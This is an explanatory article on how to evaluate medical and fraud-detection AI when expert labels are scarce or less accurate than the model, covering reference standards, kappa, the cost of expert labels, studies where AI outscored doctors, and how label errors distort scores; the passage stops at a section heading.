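# Evaluating AI when human experts are scarce or less accurate than the model

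## Why expert judgment became the standard, and where it runs out

Testing an AI system usually means giving it cases with known answers and counting how many it gets right. In chess or arithmetic, the answers are easy to get. In medicine and fraud detection, a human specialist has nearly always had to decide them, such as a radiologist reading an X-ray or an investigator reviewing a suspicious payment. An expert label is one expert's verdict on one case, used as if it were the right answer. Many accuracy figures for medical AI measure how often the system agrees with such labels.

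Expert judgment works as a standard as long as there are enough experts to label the cases and they are better at the task than the model. Either condition can fail, and fixing one often doesn't help with the other, so evaluators should identify which has failed before paying for a fix.

### What counts as the right answer

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical tests may be sold in the United States. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) defines a reference standard as the "best available method for establishing the presence or absence of the target condition." AI researchers more often call it the ground truth, and *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* (Chen, Mermel and Liu, 2021) treats the two terms as equivalent. It uses "gold standard" to mean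 a reference standard that is widely agreed on. When there is no gold standard, a proxy that correlates highly with the clinical outcome can be used instead.

A reference standard is partly a convention. According to FDA, opinion and practice among doctors, laboratories and regulators determine which method counts as the "best available". Sometimes these groups reach no consensus, and sometimes they settle on a method that everyone knows is wrong for a noticeable share of patients.

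The reference standard is easy to confuse with the human baseline, which is the score experts get on the same test under stated conditions. Suppose radiologists read a set of scans, and biopsies later show that they were right 85 percent of the time. The biopsies are the reference standard, and 85 percent is the human baseline. If the radiologists' own labels had been the reference standard, the radiologists would have scored 100 percent, and no model could have scored higher, however well it read the scans.

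Three measures describe how a yes-or-no test performs against a reference standard. *TRIAGE* (Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a heart disease screening test given to 1,000 people, 200 of whom are ill. The test flags 160 of the ill people and misses 40. It also flags 100 of the 800 healthy people.

- Sensitivity is the share of actual positives (here, the ill) that the test flags: 160 of 200, or 80 percent.
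- Specificity is the share of actual negatives (here, the healthy) that it leaves unflagged: 700 of 800, or 87.5 percent.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive: 160 of 260, or 61.5 percent.

Precision depends heavily on how common the condition is. If 1,000 people take the same test and only 20 are ill, it will flag 16 of those 20 and about 122 healthy people, so roughly one flag in nine is correct. Fraud is usually rare too, so fraud teams watch precision closely.

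All of these terms require a reference standard. When the comparison method does not qualify as one, FDA asks for "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" in place of sensitivity and specificity, although the arithmetic is identical. Chen and colleagues ask the same of AI studies. Readers can then tell from the terms whether anyone checked the answers or only compared two opinions.

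### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement makes raters look more reliable than they are. If two doctors each call 95 percent of patients healthy, they will agree on most patients even if neither looks at a single scan. Cohen's kappa corrects for this agreement by chance. The figures below come from an FDA comparison of a new test with an older, imperfect method on 220 patients. The new test can stand for an AI model and the older method for an expert.

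| | Older method positive | Older method negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New test positive | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| New test negative | 4 | 171 | 175 |
| Total | 44 | 176 | 220 |

The two agree on 40 + 171 = 211 patients, or 95.9 percent. Now suppose they had made the same number of positive calls but with no regard to each other. They would still both have said "positive" for about 45 × 44 / 220 = 9 patients and both "negative" for about 175 × 176 / 220 = 140. That makes 149 agreements by luck, or 67.7 percent. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond luck, as a share of what was possible beyond luck:

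κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.959 − 0.677) / (1 − 0.677) = 0.87

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Kappa has a weakness too, because it changes with the mix of patients. When FDA reworks the example with four times as many healthy patients and no change in how either test behaves, raw agreement rises to 97.5 percent but kappa falls to 0.81. A kappa from a specialist clinic therefore will not carry over to a screening program, and FDA discourages reporting kappa or overall agreement alone.

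Experts often agree with each other much less than the two tests in this example do. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, had US board-certified radiologists read 1,100 chest X-rays, with six readers per image. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but allows the readers to vary from image to image. Between individual radiologists, alpha was 0.51 for fractures and for enlarged hearts, and only 0.18 for lung nodules. Raw agreement exceeded 70 percent even on findings with an alpha of about 0.3, so reporting only raw agreement would have made the readings seem fairly consistent.

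### Why the answers come from experts

Evaluators rely on experts, despite how much they disagree, mostly because the truth is hard to observe directly. A biopsy can settle whether a shadow on the lung is cancer, but hospitals won't biopsy every patient whose scan looks clean, and a tumor that everyone missed may take years to become apparent. Duggan and colleagues observe that for chest X-rays, someone's interpretation of the image is often the only workable source of a reference standard.

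Fraud is hard to see for a different reason, which is that fraudsters deliberately conceal it. In *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021) describe the problem from inside the travel company Booking.com. Labels come from the company's investigators or from outside notices, such as a card issuer reporting a stolen card. Once the system blocks a payment, no such notice will arrive to show whether the block was justified.

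Even a full record of what happened next can be the wrong standard for judging a model's answers. In *CancerGUIDE*, Unell, Codella and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could identify which lung cancer treatment the US guidelines recommend for a given patient. The hospital files showed what treatment each patient had received, but this couldn't serve as an answer key because real treatment also depends on what the patient wants and which drugs are in stock. They needed oncologists to read the notes and follow the guidelines to a recommendation.

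Expert judgment also became the standard for institutional reasons. Professions certify their members to make these judgments, and courts hear physicians and forensic accountants as expert witnesses. Where no reference standard exists, FDA lets an expert panel construct one, provided the panel does so independently of the new test's results. Trials rely on experts too. In the protocol for *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*, two thoracic radiologists establish the right answer for every image without seeing what the AI or the treating physicians concluded. Evaluators who do the same will get results that doctors and regulators accept, which is an advantage, but acceptance is not evidence that the labels are right.

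### When experts are right but scarce

The first failure is expert scarcity. Experts know the answers, but they are too few, too slow, or too expensive to label enough cases.

Besides *CancerGUIDE*, which used oncologists, several recent projects have published what expert time cost them. For *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians wrote rubrics, or lists of criteria for grading an answer. Physicians in Japan created and reviewed test cases for *JHealthBench-L* (2026). Licensed therapists graded notes of therapy sessions for *TN-Eval* (2025), and for *MythTriage* (2025), clinical experts checked videos for myths about opioid addiction.

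| Project | What the expert did | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Unell and colleagues | Traced one patient's notes through cancer guidelines | 46.5 minutes; about $390 at $500 an hour |
| *TN-Eval* | Graded one therapy note | $190 |
| *JHealthBench-L* | Created one test case, with two reviews | 60 minutes planned; about ¥11,000 |
| *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* | Wrote one rubric | 17.7 minutes; $29.50 at $100 an hour |
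| *MythTriage* | Checked one video for eight myths | 3 minutes |

*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) estimates savings using a price of "up to $500 per hour" for expert oncologist labeling. That figure comes from *CancerGUIDE*, which obtained its labels through an outside contractor. It is one project's cost for US board-certified doctors, so it should not be treated as a market rate.

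Clinicians are expensive, and they also have other work to do. The rubric project took 919 hours from 20 clinicians over five months, or about nine hours per clinician per month. The *MythTriage* collection holds some 164,000 videos. At three minutes each, one expert would need about 8,200 hours to review them, and 20 clinicians working at the rubric project's pace would need nearly four years. *MythTriage* estimates the cost at about $59,500, but that assumes clinical experts earn the federal minimum wage. At $100 an hour, it would be $820,000. *TN-Eval* stopped at 50 conversations because of the expense. Fraud teams face the same limit. Tax and colleagues describe investigations as slow work for experienced people, who spend much of the time gathering evidence and writing up the decision.

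Still, more money can solve this problem, because each additional label brings the score closer to what it would be if oncologists had labeled every patient. On the 121 patient notes in *CancerGUIDE*, OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the same treatment as the oncologist 36.4 percent of the time at medium reasoning effort and 32.2 percent at minimal effort. The standard error on each figure is more than four points, so the test is too imprecise to show which setting is better. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of cases, so halving them takes four times as many notes. At the project's own rates, 484 notes would cost about $188,000 in reading time, compared with $47,000 for the original 121, which is expensive for reducing the standard error by about two percentage points.

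That may not be the true score. Two oncologists independently labeled 11 of the notes and chose the same treatment on only about seven. Eleven notes are too few to conclude much from, but the disagreement raises the question of which oncologist was right, and adding more notes will not answer it.

### When the model errs less than the experts

The second failure is expert error, in which there may be plenty of experts, but they are wrong more often than the model whose answers they grade.

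The 220 patients from the kappa example show how this affects the score. FDA also gives each patient's true condition, which an evaluator would not normally have. The older method was wrong about 15 patients and the new test about only 8, so the new test was clearly better. But graded against the older method, the new test appears to make 9 mistakes, and it was right on 8 of those. The grading also misses 7 of the new test's 8 real mistakes, because the older method made them too.

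A flawless test would have disagreed with the older method on all 15 cases the older method got wrong, for an agreement of 93.2 percent. The flawed test scored higher, at 95.9 percent. When a model is graded by its agreement with a flawed standard, improving past a certain point can therefore lower its score.

Testing more patients would do nothing to reduce the bias, according to FDA. If the evaluator tested 22,000 patients of the same kind, the percentages would stay the same and their margins of error would narrow, so the evaluator would be more confident of the wrong number. The evaluator also can't detect the problem from the agreement table. Poor agreement may mean that the new test is better than the comparison or that it is worse, and FDA sees no statistical way to tell which.

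Hiring more experts may not help either, because they may all miss what the evidence doesn't clearly show. A chest X-ray, for example, flattens the whole chest into one picture, so organs overlap and some abnormalities leave no dependable trace. For *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, radiologists therefore used the patients' CT scans as the basis for deciding which abnormalities were present, and then judged separately whether each one could be seen on the X-ray. Without the CT scans, ten radiologists could miss a nodule behind the heart and mark the X-ray clear, and a model that picked up some faint sign of the nodule would be marked wrong. Hiring an eleventh radiologist would cost more, and that radiologist would very probably agree with the other ten.

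Spending money on the CT scan would have helped because it would have provided a different kind of evidence, which another reading of the same X-ray does not. More evidence of the same kind also doesn't correct errors that come from habit. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* (Drukker, Chen and colleagues, 2023) considers a model that predicts which patients will need intensive care, with actual admissions as the reference standard. If a hospital admits some groups of patients less readily than others, the reference standard contains that bias, and ten more years of admissions from the same hospital will contain it too.

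As a rough test, the problem is scarcity if one more label from the same sort of expert would move the score toward the truth, and error if it would only make a wrong score more precise. Many evaluations have both problems, and *CancerGUIDE* may be one of them. In those cases, a method that stretches a small supply of expert labels will reproduce the experts' mistakes at a larger scale and lower cost.

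### Questions for the evaluator

Anyone running such an evaluation, or deciding whether to believe one, has to answer most of the following questions, and the early answers affect the later ones.

1. When a study reports that AI beat doctors, what supplied the right answers?
2. If the labels contain errors, how far do they shift the model's score, and in which direction?
3. Would a panel of experts do better than one, and how often would the panel still be wrong?
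4. Will some later event, such as a biopsy or a death, settle the case without anyone's opinion?
5. In fraud detection, where the system's own decisions determine which cases anyone checks, how can the missing answers be recovered?
6. If the experts are reliable but scarce, how many of their labels does it take to correct a large number of machine grades?
7. What can a test establish about a model with no answer key at all?
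8. When no available person could have produced the answer, what kind of help would let a person judge it?

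## What AI was scored against when it beat doctors

A model cannot outscore doctors when their own labels are the answer key, so every study in which AI beat doctors needed another source of correct answers. The main studies of 2025 and 2026 used the diagnosis that a patient's later tests established, the judgment of other doctors, or clinical guidelines. How much an AI win means depends on which source the study used.

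Four of the studies appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in 2026, and AI beat doctors in all of them. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compared how OpenAI's o1 models and doctors diagnosed the same patients. The *Science* version, published in April 2026, dropped "superhuman" from the title. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduced Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which has one language model play a panel of five doctors debating a case. The paper appeared in *Science* in October 2026. MIRA, which Ferber, Kather and colleagues built in Germany, takes histories, orders tests and makes diagnoses inside a simulated hospital record system. Liévin and colleagues tested how well AMIE, Google's medical chatbot, managed patients over several visits.

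Most of the figures below come from the supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a July 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*. The MAI-DxO figures come from Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026).

| System | Cases | Doctors | Doctors' score | AI's score | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 76 emergency patients, at triage | Two internists | 55.3% | 67.1% | Two other internists, from the full medical record |
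| MAI-DxO | 304 published cases | Generalists with reference works | 36% | 83% | The published final diagnosis |
| MIRA | 311 emergency patients with one of eight conditions | Ten, none listed as an emergency specialist | 78.1% | 87.8% | The diagnosis at discharge |
| AMIE | 100 scenarios played by actors | 21 primary care doctors | 72% | 95% | Specialists' ratings, partly of fit with guidelines |

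The Financial Times' *AI medical tools match or surpass doctors for advice* reported a score of 87.1 percent for MIRA and a comparison group of six doctors. The doctors' score is the same in both accounts, and MIRA leads by nine or ten points in each.

### The final diagnosis

AI's most convincing wins over doctors come from tests in which later evidence settled the diagnosis. The doctors and the model see what was known early on, and their answers are scored against a diagnosis based on later scans, biopsies and follow-up visits. This addresses expert error, because that diagnosis can be right even when every doctor in the comparison was wrong.

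For their emergency-room test, Brodeur and colleagues randomly selected 80 patients admitted through a Boston hospital's emergency room over two weeks, and could retrieve data for 79. (The *Science* version reports 76.) They copied what each patient's record contained at three points: when a nurse first assessed the patient, when the emergency doctor had finished, and when the patient was admitted to a ward or intensive care. From this information, o1 and two internists each listed up to five possible diagnoses.

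Two other internists read the whole record, independently wrote down what each patient turned out to have, and settled their disagreements in person. They then graded every list from 0 to 5, and a list passed if it contained the exact diagnosis or something very close. Before grading, software put all the lists into one format to hide who wrote them. This worked, as the graders said they couldn't tell whether a person or a machine had written the list for more than four lists in five. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes one of the model's successes, in which a patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease, explained the current illness.

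At triage, when the least information was available, o1 got a passing score on 51 of the 76 patients and the doctor in the table on 42. That doctor is probably the better of the two, since the two doctors scored 54.4 and 48.1 percent in the preprint. A nine-patient lead is modest evidence, because each percentage has a standard error of more than five points. In the preprint, o1 was ahead of both doctors at all three moments, which strengthens the evidence, but the patients were the same each time and o1's lead over the better doctor had shrunk to three patients by the time of admission. The *Nature Medicine* supplement puts the number of doctors in the study at more than 100, but most of them had answered written cases in earlier trials, and the emergency-room baseline comes from only two.

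A medical record also contains only what the hospital found out. If everyone who treated a patient missed the disease, the graders would have recorded the wrong diagnosis, and a model that gave the right one would have been marked wrong. And since the hospital had admitted all of these patients, the test couldn't show how often o1 would suspect serious illness in someone who could safely go home. Brodeur and colleagues add that emergency doctors often decide how urgent a case is and where to send the patient, and that naming the disease may matter less.

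MAI-DxO was scored against the final diagnoses of difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Nori and colleagues adapted 304 of these cases so that the doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A second model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case and releases only the information requested. A third model compares the doctor's or AI system's diagnosis with the published one.

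The gatekeeper also invents plausible results for tests that the hospital never ran. Nori and colleagues first tried the reply "Not Available", but players could tell from it that they were on the wrong track. Invented results could also reveal the diagnosis, so a panel of doctors reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies. They flagged eight as possible problems and concluded that none had revealed the diagnosis. The models might also have memorized published cases. The 56 newest cases mostly appeared after the models' training data ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on those as on the rest.

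The selection of cases is harder to correct for. None of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false positives. The test penalizes a doctor or model very little for habitually suspecting serious disease, but in a family practice that habit would send many people for scans they don't need.

MIRA's patients had more common conditions, such as appendicitis and pneumonia, but here too the team chose cases with clear answers. *Nature*'s peer review file for *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Kather, 2026) includes the referees' comments on an early draft. One referee pointed out that the team had removed patients whose diagnosis was ambiguous, although emergency doctors see such patients all the time. Another objected that a discharge diagnosis may rest on information that nobody had in the emergency room, and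 asked for a panel of emergency doctors to diagnose some of the patients from the early data alone, as a second standard.

That check would show which diagnoses a careful doctor could have reached at the time. But using it in place of the discharge diagnosis would be worse, because the standard would again be doctors' opinion.

### Other doctors as graders

Treatment decisions usually have no final answer to look up. Brodeur and colleagues tested them with five written cases and a rubric from an earlier study, which had drawn on the consensus of 25 experts. In the *Science* version, o1 earned 89 percent of the points and doctors 34 percent.

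A panel of 25 with time to confer ought to know more than one doctor answering alone, so the result is evidence that o1 gave fuller advice than individual doctors did. It can't show that o1's advice was better than the panel's, because ideas the panel hadn't thought of received no credit. The comparison also used only five cases, and in the preprint the model answered each only once.

Graders can also end up rewarding good writing. In another of the experiments, doctors scored answers to 20 teaching cases, at four stages per case, on how well the reasoning was documented. The o1-preview model got a perfect score on 78 of 80 answers, compared with 28 of 80 for senior doctors. But in the same study, o1-preview did not list significantly more of the must-not-miss diagnoses at triage than the senior doctors did.

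The MAI-DxO and MIRA teams had models do much of the grading. This reduces the need for scarce experts, but a model judge may prefer answers that resemble its own. Microsoft's judge was o3, the OpenAI model that MAI-DxO ran on in the preprint. To check the judge, Microsoft's in-house doctors regraded 112 answers, half from MAI-DxO and half from the human doctors. They disagreed with it on five, and in four of those its grading had been too strict. Errors that rare can't account for MAI-DxO's 47-point lead. In the early draft of the MIRA study, GPT-4o graded an agent that also ran on GPT-4o, and a referee complained that people had checked only the grading of diagnoses, not of medication or procedures.

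### Guidelines and the hospital's own decisions

In AMIE's test, actors played patients returning for several visits. Specialists rated the treatment plans, partly on how well they followed clinical guidelines. Guidelines draw on far more evidence than one doctor could ever see, and doctors sometimes forget them, so a model that follows them more closely is useful. But a plan that departs from the guideline for a good reason loses points, and if the guideline is out of date, the better plan may score worse. The doctors also worked through an unfamiliar text chat and had no patient charts to review.

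The MIRA evaluation scored procedure requests against what the hospital had actually done. MIRA requested 53.5 percent of the relevant procedures, and the doctors requested 38.3 percent. One referee observed that nobody had established whether the hospital's care was the best available. *CancerGUIDE* avoided using treatment records as an answer key for a similar reason. Another referee noted that the draft's scoring did not penalize requesting too many procedures, so a model that requested many would look thorough.

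The medication score in that draft was a worse measure. MIRA matched 94.6 percent of the patients' existing prescriptions, and the doctors matched only 5.1 percent. The doctors had often written "continue home meds", a valid instruction that scored zero matches, while MIRA's prompt included an instruction to list every drug.

### How the doctors' score rose from 20 to 36 percent

In Microsoft's preprint, doctors diagnosed 19.9 percent of the cases correctly. The figure was higher in the *Science* paper, at 36 percent, mainly because those doctors could look things up.

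The preprint's 21 doctors, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, practiced in the US or UK and had a median of 12 years' experience. Microsoft told them not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information, because the published cases are online and a search might have found the answer. The precaution was reasonable, but it also took away tools that doctors use every day. *의사보다 낫네* (박, 2026), a report for the Korean news site iNews24, gives the later scores as 22 percent without references and 36 percent with textbooks and web search. So about 14 of the 16 points came from the references, and the other two from whatever else had changed between the versions.

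MAI-DxO's accuracy hardly changed. It scored between 80 and 85.5 percent in the preprint, depending on its settings, and 83 percent in *Science*. But its advantage fell from four times the doctors' accuracy to "more than twice", according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). The model still won by a wide margin, but the ratio depends largely on the rules Microsoft set for the doctors.

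The choice of cases and the format of the test matter as much as access to reference works, so none of the following scores measures doctors' accuracy in general. On a second set of cases, which *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes as closer in form to hospital discharge summaries, doctors scored 47 percent and MAI-DxO 80 percent, according to 박. The doctors in MIRA, whose cases covered only eight medical conditions, scored 78 percent. In a 2025 study by McDuff and colleagues, internists scored 44 percent on the same kind of journal case as Microsoft's, but they had the case summary up front and could name ten diagnoses.

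The other condition is who the doctors are. A family doctor who suspects a rare cancer refers the patient to an oncologist, but the doctors in Microsoft's study had nobody to refer to. Nori and colleagues ask whether AI should be compared with one physician or with a hospital team of generalists and specialists. An individual generalist is the right comparison for a claim about replacing a family doctor's first guess, but a claim about solving medicine's hardest cases requires comparison with a team, and the 36 percent does not measure how a team would have done. In the draft of the MIRA study, four of the six doctors were residents (doctors still in training), and none was certified in emergency medicine. The published study used ten doctors, from internal medicine, radiology and blood cancer care.

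A fair human baseline therefore uses doctors who normally treat such patients, working with their usual references, colleagues and software. Increasingly, those doctors should have AI too. In a March 2026 American Medical Association survey cited by Chief Healthcare Executive (2026), 81 percent of doctors said they used AI in their work, although EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports that only 17 percent used it to help with diagnosis.

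### Doctors working with AI

Three trials have measured doctors alone, doctors with AI, and AI alone on the same cases. Goh and colleagues ran two of them with GPT-4, one on diagnosis in 2024 and one on treatment decisions in 2025. McDuff and colleagues ran the third with a version of Google's PaLM 2 tuned for medicine. The scores are from the supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*.

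| Trial | Cases | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | 6 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, 2025 | 5 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff and colleagues, 2025 | 302 | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

AI helped the doctors in all three trials, though barely in the first, and the AI alone scored highest each time. In the second trial, it outscored doctors using AI by less than a point.

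This pattern is at the center of a dispute that began in August 2026, when *JAMA* published an essay by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They argue that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, AI alone will also beat doctors and AI together. Having a doctor correct the AI is then "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance," as quoted in Medical Economics. According to epocrates' summary, *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), this is because clinicians sometimes misjudge when to trust a model. A doctor who overrules the AI when it is right turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Emanuel and his coauthors expect that autonomous AI that outperforms doctors could be ready for some medical work, and perhaps much of it, by 2030, Physicians Practice (2026) reports.

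The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, disagreed, replying that medicine is more than a collection of tasks, and the AMA insisted in a framework published the same month that doctors remain central to patient care, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). Other critics objected to the authors' business interests. Vinod Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, and his son Neal runs Curai Health, an online primary care company. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* quotes the writer Kent Anderson, who called the essay "basically an ad in editorial clothing". Prasad, a physician, however, thought the essay's central claim was entirely possible.

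The conflict of interest is a good reason to check the essay's evidence, but on written cases with a known answer, the evidence mostly supports the essay. Newer models may make the problem worse. When Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview the five treatment cases from the 2025 trial, it scored a median of 86 percent, compared with 41 percent for the doctors who had worked with GPT-4. The comparison did not include doctors working with o1-preview, so it is unknown how much of the improvement they would have passed on to patients.

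Written cases also leave the doctor little to add. Someone has already examined the patient and decided which facts to record, so the doctor has no chance to notice that the record is wrong or that the patient is holding something back. The AMA is right that these tests leave out part of the job, but that doesn't show that doctors do that part well enough to make up for the AI's correct answers they overrule. The AMA's position needs testing as much as the essay's does, and trials that follow real patients could test both. Microsoft has begun one with Beth Israel Deaconess, the Boston hospital where Brodeur and colleagues ran their emergency-room test.

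### Calls for a new kind of test

Writing in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Jack Gallifant and Danielle Bitterman raised the problem of examining medical AI that outperforms doctors. The *Nature Medicine* comment addressed it the following year. According to the comment's supplement, the head-to-head studies show that AI's clinical reasoning is advancing rapidly but do not establish that the systems are safe or effective in real care. The supplement also lists nine recent benchmarks that go beyond exam questions.

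The NOHARM benchmark uses 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor consulted a specialist. Experts rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm, and the evaluators checked which of these 31 language models recommended. Some models gave advice with the potential for severe harm in up to 22.2 percent of cases. Scores on existing medical knowledge tests predicted safety only moderately well, so a high diagnostic score is weak evidence that a model's advice is safe.

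These benchmarks test more of what doctors do, but most still depend on clinicians for the right answers. SCT-Bench, for example, tests how well a model judges what new information should change about a diagnosis or plan. It scores the model's answer against the spread of answers from an expert panel, so it becomes less informative as models overtake the panel.

MIRA and AMIE ran on base models that were already outdated when the papers appeared (The Decoder, *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*), so their results probably understate what current systems could do on the same cases.

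### Checking a claim that AI beats experts

1. Who or what supplied the right answers? If it was a panel of experts, the model may have beaten individual doctors, but the test can't show that it beat the panel.
2. Did the standard use evidence that neither side had, such as a biopsy or a follow-up visit?
3. Did the graders know which answers came from the AI? If a model did the grading, look for a human check on a random sample, and find out whether the judge and the system it graded were the same model.
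4. Which cases did the researchers leave out? Without healthy patients there is no false positive rate, and without ambiguous ones the task is easier than real practice.
5. Could the model have seen the cases during training? Look for separate results on cases published afterwards.
6. Were the experts people who normally do this work, and how many of them faced these particular cases?
7. What could the experts use? Check for references, colleagues, familiar software and AI.
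8. Does the scoring penalize excess? If it doesn't, long answers and extra tests will raise the score.
9. How many cases does the lead amount to, and how large is its margin of error?
10. Did the researchers test experts working with the same model? A win for AI alone doesn't reveal what happens when a doctor can overrule it.
11. Did the study measure what happened to patients afterwards, or only whether the answers were right?

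## How errors in expert labels distort a model's score

Suppose a model answers 98 percent of cases correctly, and the expert labels used to grade it are correct in 90 percent of cases. On a yes-or-no task, the model will score about 88 percent if its errors are independent of the experts' errors. Similar arithmetic explains most of the effect of label errors on a score, and evaluators can use it to work out how much they can gain by keeping the labels and changing only the scoring.

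### The agreement formula

Let *m* be the model's true accuracy and *e* the accuracy of the labels. A yes-or-no task has only two possible answers, so the model matches the label when both are right and also when both are wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, the first happens in a share *m* × *e* of cases and the second in (1 − *m*) × (1 − *e*):

measured agreement = me + (1 − m)(1 − e)

The formula assumes that mistakes are as common on positive cases as on negative ones. It also assumes conditional independence, meaning that, given the true answer, the model is no more likely to be wrong when the expert is wrong. The table uses labels that are right 90 percent of the time, and its last row drops the independence assumption.

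| Model | True accuracy | Both right | Both wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As good as the experts | 90% | 81% | 1% | 82% |
| Better than the experts | 98% | 88.2% | 0.2% | 88.4% |
| Perfect | 100% | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| Copies the experts' mistakes | 90% | 90% | 10% | 100% |

The first three models are ranked correctly, but their scores are closer together than their true accuracies. Each point of true accuracy adds only 2*e* − 1 points to the score, which is 0.8 here. If the labels were right 60 percent of the time, each point would add 0.2, so a 90 percent accurate model would score 58 percent and a perfect one 60 percent. A test with 500 cases has a standard error of about two points, which is too large to distinguish the two models.

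Some widely used labels may be nearly that bad. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists each checked 120 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert, two public collections whose labels come from software that reads the original reports. Each radiologist agreed with fewer than 60 percent of the labels. Radiologists make mistakes too, so this figure doesn't measure the labels' accuracy, but it should worry anyone using them as an answer key.

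The fourth model is no better than the experts, yet it beats the perfect one by ten points. To see when this happens, let *s* be the share of cases that the model and the label both get wrong. Start from 100 percent agreement and subtract the model's mistakes and the labels' mistakes. This subtracts each shared mistake twice, although it actually produces a match, so add *s* back twice:

measured agreement = m + e − 1 + 2s

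A perfect model is marked wrong only where the labels are wrong, so it scores *e*. An imperfect model scores better than that whenever the labels share more than half of its mistakes. In FDA's example of 220 patients, the older method supplied the labels and had made seven of the new test's eight mistakes, so the new test scored better than a perfect test would have.

### Why models and experts make the same mistakes

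One reason is that some cases are hard for everyone. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, trained five types of image-recognition network to identify skin lesions and found 823 images that all five got wrong. If the networks' mistakes had been random, there would have been about three such images at most. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, then diagnosed 190 of the hard images and 80 that every network had gotten right. They were right 66.2 percent of the time on the easy images and 29.6 percent on the hard ones.

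Bad labels probably don't explain the drop. Cino and colleagues could trace the source of 254 labels for hard images, and 245 of those were based on examining the tissue under a microscope. Blurred photographs accounted for only part of the difficulty. If these dermatologists' opinions had been used as the labels, some of the networks' errors would have been scored as correct.

Models learn mistakes from their training labels. If the radiologists who labeled a collection habitually mistake a certain harmless shadow for pneumonia, a model trained on their labels will learn to do the same, and it will be marked correct for it if the same radiologists labeled the test set. The model can then rank above a more accurate one. Slips caused by tiredness follow no pattern that a model could learn, so they mostly narrow the gaps between models' scores.

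### A rare disease

When positives are rare, expert labels that seem accurate can still make a good model score badly. Suppose 100 of 10,000 people are ill, and the expert labels have 80 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity. The experts correctly label 80 of the ill people, but they also label 99 of the 9,900 healthy people as ill. A perfect model flags exactly the 100 who are ill, so when it is scored against these labels, it appears to find only 80 of 179 positives, a sensitivity of about 45 percent.

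| | Label says ill | Label says healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, and flagged by the perfect model | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Healthy, and not flagged | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

Scored against the expert labels, the model appears to have caught only 80 of 179 patients, a sensitivity of 44.7 percent. Its precision appears to be 80 percent, because 20 of its 100 flags look like false alarms. A model that copied the labels would score 100 percent on both measures, although more than half of the people it flagged would be healthy.

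Raw agreement barely separates the perfect model from a useless one. The perfect model agrees with 98.8 percent of the labels, and a model that never flags anyone agrees with 98.2 percent.

Most of the error in the sensitivity figure comes from the experts' false alarms. If the experts caught every ill person but still mislabeled 1 percent of the healthy, the perfect model's apparent sensitivity would rise only to 50.3 percent. If they still missed 20 ill people but mislabeled only 0.1 percent of the healthy, it would rise to 89 percent. Asking a second expert to confirm the 179 positive labels would therefore correct this figure more than searching the 9,821 negative ones for the 20 missed patients, as long as the second expert doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes.

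The distortion also depends on how common the illness is among the people tested. If half of the 10,000 people were ill, labels with the same error rates would give the same perfect model an apparent sensitivity of 98.8 percent. An evaluator who sees sensitivity drop sharply when a model moves from a specialist clinic to a screening program should check the labels before concluding that the model is at fault.

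### Correcting the score directly

An evaluator who knew the labels' accuracy could run the first formula backward:

m = (score − (1 − e)) / (2e − 1)

A score of 88.4 percent against labels that are 90 percent accurate gives a true accuracy of 98 percent. But this result is sensitive to the assumed label accuracy. If the labels were 92 percent accurate, the same score would mean a true accuracy of 95.7 percent, and if they were 88 percent accurate, it would mean an impossible accuracy of slightly more than 100 percent. The correction also fails if the model shares the experts' mistakes. The next section covers how to estimate each judge's accuracy without knowing the truth, which takes several judges and further assumptions.

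Other methods leave *e* unknown and use the experts' disagreements instead. They need several labels for each case, which makes expert scarcity worse, and they address only the expert errors that show up as disagreement.

### Separating the cases on which experts agree

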